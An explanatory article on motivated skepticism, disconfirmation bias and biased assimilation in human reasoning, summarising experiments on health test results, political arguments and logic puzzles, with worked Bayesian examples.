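# Motivated skepticism and disconfirmation bias: how people judge evidence for conclusions they do not want

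## What it means to judge evidence for an unwelcome conclusion

Motivated skepticism is the habit of demanding more or better evidence for a conclusion because one does not want it to be true. Psychologists treat it as one form of motivated reasoning, in which a wish for a particular answer influences how a person gathers and weighs evidence. Few psychologists doubt that it happens, but they agree much less on how common it is and how to distinguish it from ordinary reliance on existing beliefs.

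In *Biased Reasoning*, Renner followed 590 people who came for a finger-prick cholesterol test in Berlin. Before the test, they wrote down what result they expected. Afterwards they learned their exact level, with a warning about heart disease if it was above 200 milligrams per decilitre, and rated how likely it was that the reading was wrong or a passing fluctuation. In the first round, 413 people got a bad result. The 128 of them who had expected a good result doubted the test more than people with good results did, but the 285 who had expected a bad one did not. If people simply rejected bad news, both groups should have doubted the test.

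A woman like those 128 people might eat sensibly, expect a healthy reading and get 240. The result is uncongenial to her, meaning it goes against what she believes or wants; a reading of 190 would have been congenial. She has a directional motive, a wish to reach a particular conclusion (that she is healthy). She also has an accuracy motive, a wish to reach the correct conclusion, because a real problem could kill her if untreated. If she asks for a second test, she might be acting on either motive, or just be surprised.

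### Three senses of "unwelcome"

A conclusion can be unwelcome because it contradicts what a person believes, what she wants, or what her group believes. For the woman with the reading of 240, the first two coincide. Renner's comparison partly separates them, because the 285 presumably also wanted a good result but did not expect one, and wanting it was not enough to make them doubt the result they got. At a second screening half a year later, people also doubted a good result if they had not expected it and it clashed with their first reading.

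There is also evidence that what people want affects their judgment separately from what they already believe. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes a 1987 experiment in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot of caffeine, who presumably held much the same beliefs about it but had nothing to fear from the article, showed no such doubt. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risk as mild. However, participants were not randomly assigned to be heavy caffeine consumers, so the men and women may have differed in their prior beliefs.

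The cleanest test of the group sense comes from two experiments with 1,411 American adults, reported in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026). As the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* recounts, a phony personality quiz randomly assigned participants to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" true or false. The teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand, but people set a lower bar for accepting statements that flattered their own team.

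Most experiments do not separate the senses this well. A supporter of gun control who reads that it fails to reduce crime thinks the claim is false, hopes it is false and knows her friends reject it. If she finds fault with the study, any of the three could be the reason. The senses may also overlap outside the laboratory. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss the suggestion that a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee more because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is than because she wants the next cup. They consider it an open question whether identity explains all motivated reasoning in this way.

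The ambiguity goes back at least to 1620, when Francis Bacon wrote that a person bends the evidence towards an opinion "either because it is an accepted belief or because it pleases him", which combines two of the senses. In 1924 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whom Nickerson (1998) quotes in *Confirmation Bias*, added group ties, observing that we judge a quarrel between strangers intelligently but lose that ability when our own friends or relatives are involved. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) supplied a mechanism, in which people find it unpleasant to hold two clashing thoughts and change one of them to get relief. In the 1970s critics argued that prior expectations alone could explain every supposed case of wishful thinking. By the early 1980s, according to Molden and Higgins in *Motivated Thinking*, the two camps had reached an uneasy truce.

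### Kunda's theory

Ziva Kunda revived the subject in a 1990 article by asking how a wish could affect reasoning. She answered that it influences which memories and rules of inference come to mind. People with an accuracy motive use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional motive use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want. Because people with a directional motive do not notice this selection, they feel objective.

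The woman with the reading of 240 might remember her daily walks and her long-lived grandparents but forget how much cheese she eats. She might also recall the sound rule that a single measurement proves little. The rule applies equally to a reading of 190, but after that result she would have had no reason to look for it.

Kunda had evidence for both kinds of search. In a study of memory, students persuaded that introverts do better in life recalled more episodes of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled them faster, than students persuaded that extraverts do better. As evidence of the search for rules, she cites a study that used a puzzle in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run was green. People usually ignore the base rate, the share of the city's cabs that are green, although it ought to affect their answer. Participants asked to answer as the green cab company's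 lawyer used it. Kunda conceded that these participants might simply have thought harder and happened on a rule that helped their side.

The theory also holds that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they have to build a justification that would persuade a "dispassionate observer". In one study, students watched a man get a perfect score on history questions, expecting to play a trivia game with or against him. The future opponents rated his ability lower than the future partners did. They also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it. But they still rated him above average, because they could not explain away his perfect score. The theory therefore predicts that bias is greatest when evidence is ambiguous, and that people reluctantly accept an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

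Wanting to be accurate does not simply cancel wanting a particular answer. People think more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others, but only if they learn this before seeing the evidence. Kunda suspected that when people also badly want a certain answer, they may use the extra thought to justify it better. Nobody had tested this when she wrote.

She acknowledged a weak point in the theory. Perhaps the wish only determines which question people ask ("is my test result wrong?"), and they then answer it with ordinary thinking, since people checking any hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it. In one of her own studies, participants scrutinized the implausible claim that caffeine is good for one's health about as critically as they did a threatening claim. If the wish only determines the question, wanting and expecting may bias reasoning through the same processes,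 and observing how people reason will not always show which one started it.

### Four related terms

The literature has several names for what the woman might do next, and authors do not use them uniformly.

Motivated skepticism means requiring more evidence for a conclusion because one dislikes it. A patient shows it if she would accept one good test reading but, because she dislikes the answer, wants three bad ones before she believes them. Disconfirmation bias means putting more effort into refuting arguments that conflict with one's beliefs or attitudes than into checking arguments that agree with them. The patient shows this if she spends the evening thinking of ways a bad reading could be wrong, such as a late breakfast or a badly calibrated machine, but would not have questioned a good one. Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to model how this unequal scrutiny works.

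Suppose she then reads two equally careful studies, one finding that a level of 240 is dangerous and one finding that it is harmless, and judges the second to be better science. That is biased assimilation, rating the same kind of evidence as stronger when it supports one's view than when it opposes it. The term doesn't specify how she reached that judgment, though she may have done so by looking for faults mainly in the unwelcome study. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) found both biased assimilation and one-sided faultfinding in people's responses to arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, which Taber and Lodge call a prior attitude effect, and argued back mainly against those they disagreed with.

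Confirmation bias, in the narrow sense, affects which evidence people seek, before they judge any of it. Someone who types "high cholesterol harmless" into a search engine, for example, never sees the studies that would worry her. Nickerson uses the term more widely, for partiality in both seeking and interpreting evidence. The narrow sense is more useful here because how people seek evidence doesn't always match how they judge it. Some people look for unwelcome material in order to refute it, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, so what a person reads is weak evidence about her motives. Hutmacher and colleagues consider the judging stage the clearest place to observe motivated reasoning, and it is the stage researchers have studied most.

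### Priors and likelihood ratios

To say that someone has marked evidence down too far, one needs an idea of how far it should have moved her. The usual yardstick is Bayes' rule, which has two ingredients. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a multiplication:

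odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the woman thought there was a 20 percent chance that her cholesterol was too high, or odds of 1 to 4, and that the test gives a high reading for 90 percent of people whose level is too high and 10 percent of people whose level is fine. A high reading is then nine times as probable if her cholesterol is too high, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Her odds become 9 to 4, or about 69 percent. A man who started at 60 percent and also got a high reading should end at about 93 percent. The two still disagree after seeing the same kind of result, and neither has made a mistake. If the test gave high readings equally often to both groups, the ratio would be 1 and a high reading should not change anyone's estimate.

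If she dislikes the result and therefore treats the ratio as 2, she ends at 33 percent and can go on thinking she is probably fine. An onlooker who sees only her final opinion cannot detect the error in the ratio. Someone who started at 1 percent and used the correct ratio of 9 would end at about 8 percent, more convinced of being healthy than she is, but without any bias. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that, for this reason, an experiment that shows only that people kept their opinion after reading contrary evidence has not shown that they reasoned badly. They may have moved a little from a strong starting point, or they may have met the same arguments before and already taken them into account.

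Kahan also uses the ratio to separate belief from group loyalty. A person who wants to be accurate should weigh new evidence by standards that do not depend on her prior. If her prior influences the weight, she will learn slowly, and if it alone determines the weight, she will never learn. Kahan calls this confirmation bias, a term that also has other meanings. In identity-protective reasoning, as he calls it, the outlook of her group determines the weight. The two look alike on old controversies, where most people already believe what their group believes. On a new issue, people with no real prior should show no confirmation bias, but identity-protective reasoning may still divide them along group lines straight away.

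### The standard experiment

Most research on unequal judgment uses a version of the same design. Experimenters write two versions of a study, with the same sample and methods but opposite findings. They give each version to people on both sides of the question and ask how sound the study is. The best-known early example, a 1979 experiment on the death penalty, instead gave every participant one study on each side.

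In a 1989 experiment, Kunda and a colleague had participants read a detailed report that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy caffeine users had a reason to object to the first finding, and light users to the second. Participants with a reason to object named fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods as less sound, including even the sample size and the prestige of the research institution. They could still tell the study's stronger features from its weaker ones, but they rated all of them lower. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled many such experiments on political questions and found an average correlation of .245 between how well a finding suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it. The effect is reliable but modest, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in judgments.

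Because the methods are identical in both versions, a difference in ratings must come from the conclusion. Because both camps read both versions, general distrust of scientists cannot explain the difference. The design does not show why the conclusion mattered. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that the findings on climate change fit equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but differ in what they find credible. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise a similar objection to the standard designs in general. Experimenters can randomly assign the evidence but usually not people's politics, which are tied to beliefs formed over a lifetime.

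When two camps rate the same study differently, the gap also doesn't show which camp is misjudging it, since a seven-point scale of study quality has no correct answer. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, addressed this by having some participants rate a study before they knew its result and using those blind ratings as the benchmark. Across four studies with 4,010 people, they also measured what participants believed about a policy separately from what they wanted, and found that each biased the ratings independently. This is the best evidence so far that both beliefs and preferences bias ordinary partisans' judgments, although Hutmacher and colleagues note that liking a policy may lead people to believe it works, or the reverse, and two questionnaire items cannot fully separate these possibilities.

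Hubeny and colleagues avoided the problem by using teams to assign the motive at random, but the loyalties were only a few minutes old and hardly anyone cares about the facts involved. Their design shows that group motive can bias judgment without help from prior knowledge, but not how much of the bias in a real political dispute comes from that motive. None of these designs can determine whether a reader who trusts her prior is entitled to look harder at a study that contradicts it, because the answer depends on one's view of good reasoning.

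## Motivated skepticism and the amount of evidence people demand

A reader's rating of a study's quality doesn't show how long she looked for faults before giving it. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published *Motivated Skepticism*, which reported three experiments that measured this search. They expected people to stop looking early when the evidence favoured the conclusion they wanted, and to keep looking when it didn't.

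In the first experiment, participants decided which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work closely with the one they chose. One of the students was dislikable. Participants saw the information piece by piece and could stop whenever they felt sure. They needed less information to decide that the dislikable student was less intelligent than to decide that he was more intelligent, presumably because they didn't want to work with him. But they may also have already assumed that unpleasant people are less intelligent, in which case they would have needed less evidence to reach that conclusion.

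The other two experiments used a fake medical test, which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert describes in a newspaper article quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. The experimenters said they were testing for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green would mean they had the deficiency, and others believed it would mean they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, but it suggested a deficiency only to the second group.

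Participants for whom the unchanged strip was bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished. They were also more likely to test themselves again, thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate. The chance that a slow strip might still turn green does not explain the difference in waiting, because the other group had the same reason to wait, since a late change would have revealed a deficiency.

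Dangerous deficiencies are usually rare, and this objection is harder to answer. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, point out that a patient may want a second opinion on a dire diagnosis because it is improbable, however she feels about it. The same doubt applies to the enzyme experiments.

People's own explanations don't establish whether they retest out of denial or reasonable doubt, either. *HIV retesting prevalence among clients accessing anti-retroviral therapy and HIV testing services* covers clinics in Ghana, where between 22 and 25 percent of clients at treatment centres took another test in the year of their diagnosis. Asked why people retest, 854 respondents mentioned confirming the result and 307 mentioned denial and doubt. One health worker said that people who test at smaller facilities tend not to believe the result until Korle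 Bu, a large hospital in Accra, confirms it. They could be in denial, or they could have good reason to trust small facilities less.

### How bad news raises the bar

Ditto and Lopez attributed their results to how much people think, and left open whether the thinking itself is biased. An unwelcome result feels bad, which prompts a person to think harder about it. Anyone who thinks hard about almost any piece of evidence will find other explanations for it, such as a faulty test strip or a bad night's sleep. Each alternative makes the evidence less decisive, so the person needs more of it to be convinced. Good news doesn't prompt this extra thought, so people take it at face value.

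In Bayes' rule, an alternative explanation for a result lowers its likelihood ratio. The cholesterol test described earlier gives a high reading to 90 percent of people with high cholesterol and 10 percent of healthy people, a ratio of 9. If a woman with a high reading remembers eating a late breakfast, and believes that 30 percent of healthy people would get a high reading after such a breakfast, the ratio falls to 3. She has made no mistake so far, but she is biased because she wouldn't have looked for reasons to doubt a low reading.

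This differs from simply wanting to deny bad news. Someone who refuses to believe it should reject strong and weak evidence alike, whereas someone thinking hard about it should notice the difference, perhaps better than a person with good news would. Ditto and four colleagues tested this in 1998, in a study that Molden and Higgins describe. The experimenters told all participants that they had tested positive for TAA, a fictitious enzyme. Half believed that it was good for their health and half that it was bad. The experimenters also told some participants that the test gave a false positive 10 percent of the time, and others that it did so 0.05 percent of the time.

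Participants who received bad news took the test's reliability into account. They largely dismissed the less reliable test and judged the more reliable one somewhat more valid. Those who received good news judged the test highly valid whichever reliability figure they heard.

How far they were right depends on how common the enzyme is. Suppose that 5 percent of people have it and that the test never misses a case. With a false-positive rate of 10 percent, a person who tests positive has about a 34 percent chance of having the enzyme. With a rate of 0.05 percent, the chance is about 99 percent. On these assumptions, the people who dismissed the unreliable test were close to correct, and those who accepted it were badly wrong. But the bad-news group should have been almost certain after the reliable test, and they moved only part of the way. More thinking explains why they were sensitive to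 the error rate, but it doesn't so easily explain their remaining doubt, which looks more like reluctance.

Ditto and his colleagues also kept some participants too busy with another mental task to think much about their result. These participants were far less critical of bad news. If people rejected bad news by reflex, distraction should not have made them less critical. The finding fits the effort-based account well, but it also fits Kunda's theory. She argues that people must construct a respectable justification for believing what they want, which also takes effort.

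Other experiments support the middle steps of the account. Molden and Higgins describe one in which people read reports of a strong or weak link between caffeine and serious illness. The women with the most to fear put the most effort into looking for flaws and found the most. But as in the earlier caffeine experiment, they may have held different beliefs from the others. *Motivated Reasoning* (2000) avoids this problem because the experimenters created participants' brand preferences in both of its experiments. Participants still processed messages that went against their preference more systematically. Political studies that count the counterarguments people write down find much the same imbalance.

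Evidence for the first step, in which the bad feeling sets off the thinking, is less direct. In a 1982 experiment that Molden and Higgins recount, participants took an intelligence test, rode an exercise bicycle hard, and then learned their scores. Those who learned them five minutes after the ride were still physically worked up but no longer attributed this to the exercise, so they took it for a reaction to the result. They strongly tended to attribute a good score to their own ability and a poor one to bad luck. This tendency was only slight in people who learned their scores after one minute, when they still knew why their hearts were racing, or after nine, when they had calmed down. Feeling therefore seems to drive self-serving explanations, but this experiment didn't measure how closely anyone examined the test.

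### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote in 1991 that people in effect ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike. The answer to the first question is nearly always yes, because all but the most outlandish claims have some support, while the answer to the second is often no, because almost any evidence can be criticized. A person can therefore look honestly at the same evidence and reach whichever conclusion she hoped for.

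Each standard is reasonable on its own. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), Dawson, Gilovich and Regan compared them to the standards of American courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial but only a balance of probability in a civil one, and so could acquit O. J. Simpson in one and find him liable in the other. Unlike a court, which sets its standard by the kind of trial, a motivated reasoner sets hers by the verdict she wants. When Dawson and colleagues asked people which standard was appropriate for judging a factual claim, those who wanted to reject it endorsed a version of "Must I believe it?" and those who wanted to accept it endorsed a version of "Can I believe it?" Apparently people don't feel that they are cheating, because they think they have picked the right standard.

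Dawson and colleagues then looked for a case in which "Must I?" would improve someone's reasoning, and chose a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back, and the task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check it. The correct cards are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 20 percent of people typically get this right. Many pick the 4, which could fit the rule but can't refute it, and forget the 7.

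In the first of two experiments, 44 students filled in a questionnaire that clearly sorted them into people with strong, changeable emotions and people with steadier ones. The experimenter then described a study of monks and rabbis and gave the students a rule to test, for instance that everyone in the study with steady emotions (low emotional lability) had died early. Four cards stood for four of the men, labelled "low emotional lability", "high emotional lability", "early death" and "late death", and students chose two to turn over. Among students whose own type died early according to the rule, 46 percent chose the correct two cards, compared with 10 percent of the others. Picking two cards at random would succeed about one time in six. Nearly everyone chose the card for the type named in the rule, so the difference came from whether they also chose "late death", which could show that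 the rule was false.

In the second experiment, the rules were stereotypes, such as "All women are bad drivers", and 80 students could choose as many cards as they liked. When the rule insulted their own group, 52 percent solved the puzzle, compared with 16 percent when it insulted another group, 14 percent when it complimented their own and 20 percent when it complimented another. Familiarity can't explain the difference, because people knew the compliments to their own group as well as they knew the insults.

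Prior belief might explain some of this effect, however. A woman testing the rule about drivers probably knows several women who drive well, and earlier researchers had found that people do better on this puzzle when they already suspect the rule is false. This is less of a problem for the first experiment, because few students can have had an opinion on whether steady emotions shorten lives. But that experiment was small. Of the 24 students threatened by the rule, 11 solved the puzzle, compared with 2 of the other 20.

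The threatened students had not become better at logic. Dawson and colleagues doubted that they would do any better on the version with letters and numbers, because their thinking had been closer to "this can't be right" than to a method. People who ask "Must I?" can still answer yes. In other experiments by the same group, people who were reluctant to accept a claim examined the evidence carefully and accepted the claim if the evidence was solid.

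### Too little scrutiny of good news

In both the enzyme study and the card puzzle, people who had no complaint about the conclusion reasoned worse. They ignored a two-hundredfold difference in how often a test gave false positives, or forgot the one card that mattered. Molden and Higgins cite a similar imbalance in work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock (1998). People think of ways a theory they favour almost came true when events go against it, but not of ways it almost failed when events support it, although near failures are as informative as near successes.

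The same lopsidedness can arise just from when a person stops checking. The cholesterol test discussed earlier is wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction. The table shows how often a person would end up with the wrong belief under four ways of using the test, assuming that repeated tests err independently.

| What the person does | Level too high, believes it is fine | Level fine, believes it is too high |
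|---|---|---|
| Takes one test and accepts it | 10% | 10% |
| Always takes three and goes with the majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Accepts a low first reading, but after a high one takes two more and goes with the majority | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| Retests after every high reading, up to three tests, and believes the first low one | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Someone who follows the third rule treats every reading she takes fairly, and her extra checks of bad news cut her false alarms from 10 percent to 1.9 percent. Yet she is almost four times as likely to be falsely reassured as someone who always takes three tests. Nearly all of that error, 10 of the 10.9 percentage points, comes from good first readings that she never checked. To reduce it, she should check good news more, since checking bad news less would help little.

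The fourth rule is worse because it ignores earlier evidence. A person who gets two high readings and then a low one still has evidence that her level is too high, with a combined likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 × 1/9, or 9. If she believes the last reading, she is disregarding the first two, and if she kept testing long enough she would be sure to get a low one. If she instead keeps a tally and stops only when low readings outnumber high ones, the chance that she wrongly reassures herself is only one in nine, even if she is willing to test forever. That is barely above the 10 percent for a single test. Stopping when one likes the answer is therefore much more dangerous for people who forget the earlier results, or for anyone who hears only the last one.

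Gesiarz and colleagues built a game in which an unwelcome answer was no less likely than a welcome one. Eighty-four participants watched televisions and telephones go by on a conveyor belt and judged whether the factory they were in made mostly televisions or mostly telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked. They gained points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one. Each participant had also "invested" in one type of factory. Visits to that type earned them points and visits to the other type lost them points, whatever they answered, so they had reason to hope for one type but nothing to gain by guessing it more often.

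Participants guessed the welcome answer more often anyway. They mistook 31 percent of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones and 25 percent of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. They also stopped watching sooner when they chose the welcome answer, and a smaller share of the items they had seen supported it. A second sample of 92 people did the same. The effect is modest, but a belief that bad outcomes are rare can't explain it in this game.

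To find the source of the bias, Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a model in which a person's judgment moves between two boundaries, one for each answer, as they see more items. Wanting one answer could make the judgment start closer to that answer or move towards it faster. The best-fitting model included both effects. The shift in starting point was tiny, and its influence would fade as evidence came in. The difference in speed appeared in 87 percent of participants and would persist, because they gave each welcome item too much weight. Stopping early therefore did not account for all of the bias, and watching for longer would not reliably have removed it.

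Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, repeated the game and replicated only part of the earlier result. The 43 people in their control group again accepted the welcome answer on weaker evidence, but they did not view fewer items before accepting it. At least in this game, the claim that people want stronger evidence for bad news is better supported than the claim that they want more of it.

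Another 40 people played while expecting to give a speech on an unknown topic, on camera, before a panel of judges. The bias disappeared in this group, which correctly identified 77 percent of unwelcome factories and 76 percent of welcome ones, compared with 72 and 80 percent in the control group. This seems to conflict with the card puzzle, in which threatened students worked harder to refute a rule. The difference is probably that the conclusion itself threatened those students, so refuting it would have removed the threat. In the factory game, people would still have to give the speech whatever they concluded about a factory, and anxiety may have made them readier to believe that things were going badly.

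A good outcome may not be enough to produce the bias even in calm people, as the title of *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) announces. The paper models a motivated reasoner as someone who behaves as if she had received two pieces of evidence, the real one and an imaginary one that favours what she wants to believe:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio × pull of the wish

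If a question doesn't engage any motive, the last term is 1, and the same person follows Bayes' rule exactly. On this view, she has no general bias toward pleasant answers, and one has to check for each question whether she has a stake in the answer.

People also gather evidence unevenly when they have little reason to prefer either answer. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants made a simple perceptual choice and could then look again before choosing a second time. They looked more at the option they had already picked, especially if they were confident in it, and this uneven looking predicted their second choice. What they saw affected that choice only when they controlled where they looked. So a person who keeps returning to the evidence for her own side may be protecting a conclusion she wants, or may simply be favoring the one she reached first.

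## Disconfirmation bias and the search for counterarguments

People who spend longer on an unwelcome result also think of more objections to it, but the enzyme experiments did not show how they find those objections. Edwards and Smith proposed in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people start searching their memories for objections when an argument contradicts something they already believe.

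### The memory-search model

Suppose an opponent of the death penalty reads an argument that the penalty should stay because an executed murderer can never commit another crime. The argument automatically brings related material to mind, including her own opinion. Because the argument conflicts with that opinion, she deliberately searches her memory for something that would undermine the argument, either by contradicting its premise or counting against its conclusion. She may recall that a life sentence also keeps murderers off the streets, or that courts sometimes convict innocent people. She then combines what she finds with her other thoughts about the argument to judge its strength.

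A supporter of the death penalty who reads the same argument doesn't search for counterarguments. He may know as much about life sentences as the opponent does, but he has no reason to think of them. On this account, both readers could fairly weigh everything that comes to mind and still disagree about the argument, because the opponent has thought of more objections.

Two rival explanations also predict that she will find the argument weak. She may already have more objections in memory, since people tend to remember material that suits their views. Or, as Edwards and Smith interpret Kunda's theory, she may search for support for her own position whatever she is reading. Like the memory-search model, both explanations predict that most of her thoughts will favour her own side. But they also predict that she will have about as many thoughts about arguments she agrees with as about arguments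 she rejects, whereas the memory-search model predicts more thoughts about the arguments she rejects.

Edwards and Smith surveyed 112 students at the University of Michigan, and 54 of them came back four to six weeks later for an experiment on seven topics: abolishing the death penalty, hitting a child, hiring quotas for minorities, parental consent for abortion, adoption by gay couples, death sentences for murderers under 16, and random alcohol checks on drivers. On each topic the students read one argument for and one against, each with a single premise and a conclusion, and rated its strength from 1 to 7. Edwards and Smith told them to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise.

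On five of the seven topics, students with clear opinions took longer to read arguments against their own view and rated them about half as strong as arguments for it. The evidence is weaker for reading time than for ratings. Across all the students, the correlation between opinion and rating on those five topics ranged from .38 to .78 in size, while the correlation between opinion and reading time never exceeded .39.

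The students then had three minutes per topic to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On the same five topics, those who disagreed with the conclusion wrote more refutations than those who agreed, but the rival explanations also predict this. The total number of thoughts is a better test. On five topics, students wrote more thoughts when they disagreed with the conclusion, but the difference was statistically reliable on only three.

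The model's predictions failed for death sentences for young murderers and for alcohol checks, where students' opinions had no reliable effect on their ratings, reading times or thoughts. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students knew and cared too little about these topics to look for objections. But the students rated their knowledge of gay adoption almost as low (2.50 on a four-point scale, against 2.48 for each of the other two topics), and their ratings and reading times on that topic showed a clear bias.

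### Strong feelings and repeated objections

People who feel strongly about a topic usually say they know more about it, so in a second experiment Edwards and Smith tried to separate feeling from knowledge. They tested 212 students at Brown University on facts about the death penalty and invited back only those with middling scores. Eighty-five students then read a single argument against the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty, who disagreed with the argument, listed an average of 5.21 thoughts, of which 4.02 were refutations. Opponents of the death penalty listed an average of 3.45 thoughts. Because the two groups knew about the same amount, this result is better evidence against the rival explanations.

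Supporters with strong feelings wrote more refutations than supporters whose opinions were just as extreme but less emotional. Among opponents, strong feelings did not lead to more arguments in favour. So emotion seems to make people attack the other side's arguments more, but not defend their own side's more.

Some of the extra refutations were repeats, however. In the first experiment, one student answered the claim that gay couples should not adopt by writing that such couples can give as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they can give as much monitoring and financial support. Edwards and Smith counted these as one objection stated twice, although they had asked for distinct thoughts. In the second experiment, supporters with strong feelings repeated themselves far more than anyone else. They may have run out of new objections or been too worked up to notice the repetition.

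### Arguments from real political campaigns

The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge thought one-line arguments were too tame to provoke much bias, so they took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from the publications of interest groups and political parties. Their two studies had 126 and 136 participants, all students at Stony Brook University in New York. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

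In one task, students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it from 0 to 100. The table shows how strongly their own attitudes predicted these ratings. Each number is the rise in a student's net rating (arguments for minus arguments against) as her attitude goes from completely against the policy to completely in favour, with both on scales from 0 to 1. A 0 would mean that attitudes made no difference, and an asterisk marks numbers that differ reliably from 0.

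| Issue and study | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third | Weakest attitudes | Strongest attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, study 1 | .42* | −.23 | .67* | .08 | .65* |
| Gun control, study 1 | .47* | .69* | .63* | .48* | .54* |
| Affirmative action, study 2 | .38* | .26 | .51* | .05 | .49* |
| Gun control, study 2 | .33* | .10 | .48* | .26 | .29* |

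Students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue were biased in every case, but the results for the others were less consistent. In the first study, the least knowledgeable students were as biased about gun control as the most knowledgeable, and the strength of students' attitudes made little difference on gun control in either study. Each subgroup had only 17 to 24 members, so a number without an asterisk is weak evidence that the group was fair. Testing whether knowledge itself makes people more biased would require larger samples.

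The computer also recorded how long students spent on each argument. On average, they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50 percent) longer on arguments they disagreed with. Students with little knowledge and weak attitudes spent longer on arguments they agreed with.

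In the second study, students also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments, averaging 2.5 thoughts per argument. Uncongenial arguments drew more thoughts than congenial ones, and almost all of these were critical. Some students brought up new facts or attacked the source. But many, despite the instructions, wrote only that they disliked the argument or its conclusion, which took little searching of memory.

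### Choosing arguments and judging them

In its narrow sense, confirmation bias means avoiding opposing arguments altogether, which researchers also call selective exposure. Taber and Lodge measured this in another task by letting students open eight of 16 hidden arguments. Each argument was labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns, so students knew which side it would take. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened about six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

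When students did open an argument from the other side, they spent about two seconds longer on it, and knowledgeable students spent more than five seconds longer. So the same people can avoid opposing arguments but examine them more closely when they meet them. These tendencies call for different remedies, because showing people more opposing arguments would reduce selective exposure but also give them more to refute.

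In *Deliberation enhances the confirmation bias in politics*, Dickinson (2020) gave shorter versions of both gun-control tasks to 197 American college students. More liberal students opened fewer arguments for gun rights and found them weaker, but the preference for one's own side was mild. Dickinson's estimates imply that a strong conservative would open about 3.7 of the six gun-rights arguments and a strong liberal about 2.6.

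In *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009) tested whether the bias in judging arguments depended on the issue or how the arguments were written. They used eight local and national issues and varied the format of the arguments. They again found that people could not set their prior beliefs aside, and the format made no difference. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from a few badly chosen arguments, but the participants were again students taking political science courses.

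### What thought listing misses

In both of Edwards and Smith's experiments, students rated an argument before listing their thoughts about it, so the lists show what they could say against the argument, which may differ from what they thought while judging it. In the model, objections lower the rating, but a student who disliked an argument at once could have given it a low rating and then thought of objections to justify it. Reading times avoid this problem because the computer recorded them before the rating, but they don't show what the student was thinking.

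Counting counterarguments also doesn't measure their quality. Someone who finds four real flaws in a bad argument gets the same score as someone who makes four poor excuses or states one excuse four times. And if a reader lists few objections to an argument she likes, that doesn't prove she accepted it without checking, because she may have checked it years ago.

Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) examined this last possibility in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*. Political science students may well have weighed the standard arguments about gun control and affirmative action long before entering a laboratory. Stanley and colleagues therefore recruited 3,001 people online and used five issues that are less often in the news: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard and standardized tests in schools.

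Participants read a neutral description of one issue and chose a side. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, eight reasons for their side, eight against it, or all 16, and said whether each was new to them. Of the 1,000 people who saw both sides, 85 changed their minds. The other 915 rated reasons for their own side about 1.8 points higher than reasons for the other. Adjusting for how much they already knew and how many of the reasons were new reduced the gap only to about 1.6 points. Even the 234 who said they had chosen without any reason favoured their own side by about 1.4 points, so past deliberation is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

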